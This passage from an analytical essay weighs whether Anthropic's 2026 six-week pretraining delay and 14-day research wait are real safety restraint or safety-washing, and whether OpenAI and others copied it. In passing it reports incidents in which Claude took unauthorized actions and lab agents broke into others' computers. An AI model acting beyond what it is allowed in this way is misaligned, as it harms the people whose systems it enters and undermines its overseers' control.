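| Step | How much it slows dangerous AI | Where the cost to Anthropic falls | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days | Later sales of the next model, and part of its lead | Little without inside access |
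| Wait 14 days before using a new model for research | About 2 weeks for fully automated AI research, and 4 weeks for automating nearly all white-collar work | Slower research, but no lost sales during the wait | Little without inside access |
| Move more than 100 staff | Depends on how long they stay | Slower work on capabilities | Evaluators and former staff could say |

The first estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continue during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this delay. The second estimate assumes that the lab keeps the waiting period throughout "takeoff", when AI rapidly speeds up its own development. Anthropic has only promised to try the wait as an experiment, so its actual effect could be much smaller. Lifland still called it "non-negligible" and saw some value in practising the method.

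Waiting 42 days to start training a model delays progress by only two or three days, because researchers can use the time to improve their methods and run smaller experiments. The model they start in January should therefore be better than the one they would have started in November. By the time AI can do their work for them, they will probably have trained several more models and made up nearly all the lost time.

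A company can still lose a lot of money in the meantime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the next Claude would bring in $200 million a week more than the current one. If Anthropic releases it six weeks late, it loses $1.2 billion in sales, even if its research later catches up to within three days of where it would have been. Customers who switch to a competitor during those weeks may never return. The separating condition depends on the $1.2 billion, while the effect on public safety depends on the three days and whatever Anthropic achieves with better security and alignment.

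Unlike the pretraining delay, the waiting period need not lose Anthropic any sales at first, because Anthropic can sell a new model while it waits to use it in research. Yet Lifland estimates that the wait slows dangerous AI about five to seven times as much as the pretraining delay does. A lab that wanted to look careful while giving up the least revenue would therefore choose the wait, and so would a careful lab that wanted the most safety for the revenue it gave up.

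The release might slip by less than six weeks, because better methods could also shorten the work that follows pretraining. If it slipped by only two and a half days, the loss would be about $70 million. Even when the model comes out, outsiders won't be able to tell which figure is closer unless they learn Anthropic's original release date.

### Restraint after an accident

Amodei stressed that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. Both companies' earlier pauses had followed incidents, so they are weaker evidence of care. A lab whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has selfish reasons to stop and repair its systems, because a second break-in could bring lawsuits and a government crackdown.

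OpenAI's two-week pause in August was its first for safety reasons, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack, though the attack had made them more urgent. The company said the safeguards had come at great cost but gave no total. Outside experts estimated that the computing power used to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delay to its research probably cost far more.

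OpenAI's other reason for restraint that month was that Astra appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold. OpenAI was at least partly keeping a promise it had made in the first version of its framework in 2023, long before it knew which model would trigger it. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it planned to delay the release. Anthropic had made a similar promise to pause but withdrew it before having to act on it, so OpenAI has the better record in this respect.

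Anthropic disclosed its own summer pauses on September 1. After three incidents it had made public in July, it stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, which gave the pause a definite end condition, at least inside the company. The November delay, by contrast, ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

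### Publicity, politics or a delay needed anyway

In a comment on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell if the pause was "safety-washing". Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to use its chips for the later stages of training. The pause would then be a normal gap between pretraining runs, and the company would have lost almost nothing by calling it a pause.

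Jacob Young replied that Amodei had made the claim so publicly that somebody would blow the whistle if it were a cover for racing ahead. This is a good reply to the suggestion that Amodei lied, but it works less well if his claim was true but gave Anthropic too much credit. If the next run would have started four weeks late anyway, and Anthropic added two weeks for security and described all six as a safety measure, its employees might not think this worth exposing. Anthropic had also asked pretraining researchers to work on safeguards and security in the summer, which could have slowed preparations for the run.

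Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was taking several costly steps at once. Together they should be stronger evidence than one step alone, but they aren't independent. If a pretraining run won't start until January, a lab gives up less by lending the people who would have worked on it to other teams. The delay and the reassignments therefore amount to somewhat less than two separate signals.

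The timing also raises a political suspicion. Heather A. Cam noted that the six weeks would end close to when the new Congress takes its seats, and was "slightly more scared" that the pause was a "fake out". A lab that expects new laws has a reason to look responsible while legislators write them. But in the same essay, Amodei asked for the government to have the power to block training, which a company hoping to avoid regulation would be unlikely to want. He might still hope to shape a law he regards as inevitable. A better test will be whether Anthropic keeps its waiting period if Congress passes nothing.

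Fudan University described a similar suspicion about an earlier call by Anthropic for the industry to slow down. The call came days after reports that the company had filed confidentially for a share offering at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and outside observers linked the two. This explanation fits the November announcement less well, because Anthropic had sold its shares eleven days earlier, and a company trying to raise the offer price would have made the announcement before the sale. Its staff and founders still own shares, however, and benefit if the price goes up.

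A commenter called Afterimage also replied that faking a pause would sacrifice trust in Anthropic for very minor gains. Afterimage did not expect Amodei to cheat on safety unless superintelligence was only months away. This is a reason to believe the November announcement, but it also limits what the announcement shows, because the most important decisions would come in those last few months, when the gains from cheating would no longer be minor.

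Embedded evaluators such as METR could settle much of this by establishing whether the pretraining run was ready in November, whether Anthropic had the chips for it, and what the company used them for instead. Publishing a short answer would be more useful to outsiders than another essay by the chief executive.

### Did rivals copy the restraint?

Amodei answers doubts about Anthropic's strategy by arguing that its example changes other companies. In the "race to the top" he describes, competitors adopt Anthropic's published safety techniques and match its responsible practices to attract staff. When someone accepts a job because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have told them this. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect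 with customers and the media.

The table compares what Anthropic did with what its rivals did next.

| Anthropic's act | What rivals did | Did they copy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published a scaling policy in September 2023 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within eight months, and most others after the Seoul pledge | Yes, though many did so under a deadline |
| Allowed itself weaker safeguards if a careless competitor went ahead, October 2024 | OpenAI adopted a similar provision in April 2025 | Possibly |
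| Restricted Mythos Preview | OpenAI offered a cybersecurity product to selected partners, building on an older programme | Unclear |
| Refused the Pentagon's terms | OpenAI announced its own deal within hours | No |
| Gave evaluators employee-like access | OpenAI promised the same, then gave narrower access | In part |
| Delayed pretraining without an incident | OpenAI had already delayed its own training after one | No |
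| Adopted a 14-day wait | OpenAI called for limits on superintelligence, without a waiting period | No, it endorsed the aim |

Scaling policies are Amodei's best example because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same basic idea with no summit deadline to meet. The later policies are weaker evidence because governments had asked for them by then. The table's second row is a less favorable example because labs that copy each other's safeguards may also copy each other's exceptions, although OpenAI could easily have thought of its provision independently.

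Labs have copied documents and procedures more readily than acts that lose them sales. One would expect this if they are competing for recruits, because a company can show a published policy to every candidate. It would also mean that the race to the top works best for the practices that reveal least about a lab's motives, since a practice that attracts staff and customers is worth copying whatever those motives are. Copying these practices may well make the public safer.

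Mowshowitz also worried that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think it will help them fit in, which could give other companies a false impression of how much it matters to recruits. He still thought the hiring mechanism's effects were usually good. His larger objection was that Anthropic leads both a race to safer practices and a race to superintelligence, and that the safety race is not worth the other if even its "top" is far from safe enough. Amodei acknowledges the tension, writing that a leading company can push others harder toward better practices but also accelerates the field by being ahead.

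Amodei and Mowshowitz also disagree about Anthropic's record. Amodei wrote that the company had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz replied that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force it to act in ways that outsiders can't easily see. The cases from 2026 support Mowshowitz's account. The Pentagon dispute fits Amodei's description, the weakened scaling policy does not, and the summer pauses came after accidents that left Anthropic little choice.

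OpenAI's response on November 30 was mostly an endorsement. *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI essay in which Altman and Brockman called for shared limits, also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That criticism is reasonable until OpenAI names the thresholds at which labs would have to prove their safeguards, and too harsh if it does. OpenAI had also published data on how well its models predict text, which Mowshowitz called an excellent sign. Competitors can study such data, so a lab gives up more by publishing it than by agreeing with an essay.

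How much good a lab's restraint can do also depends on whether other labs copy it. Suppose OpenAI is three weeks behind Anthropic when Anthropic decides to wait six weeks. If OpenAI carries on, it builds the world's most capable model at most three weeks later than Anthropic would have. If OpenAI also waits six weeks, the full six weeks are available for safety work, and Anthropic keeps its lead.
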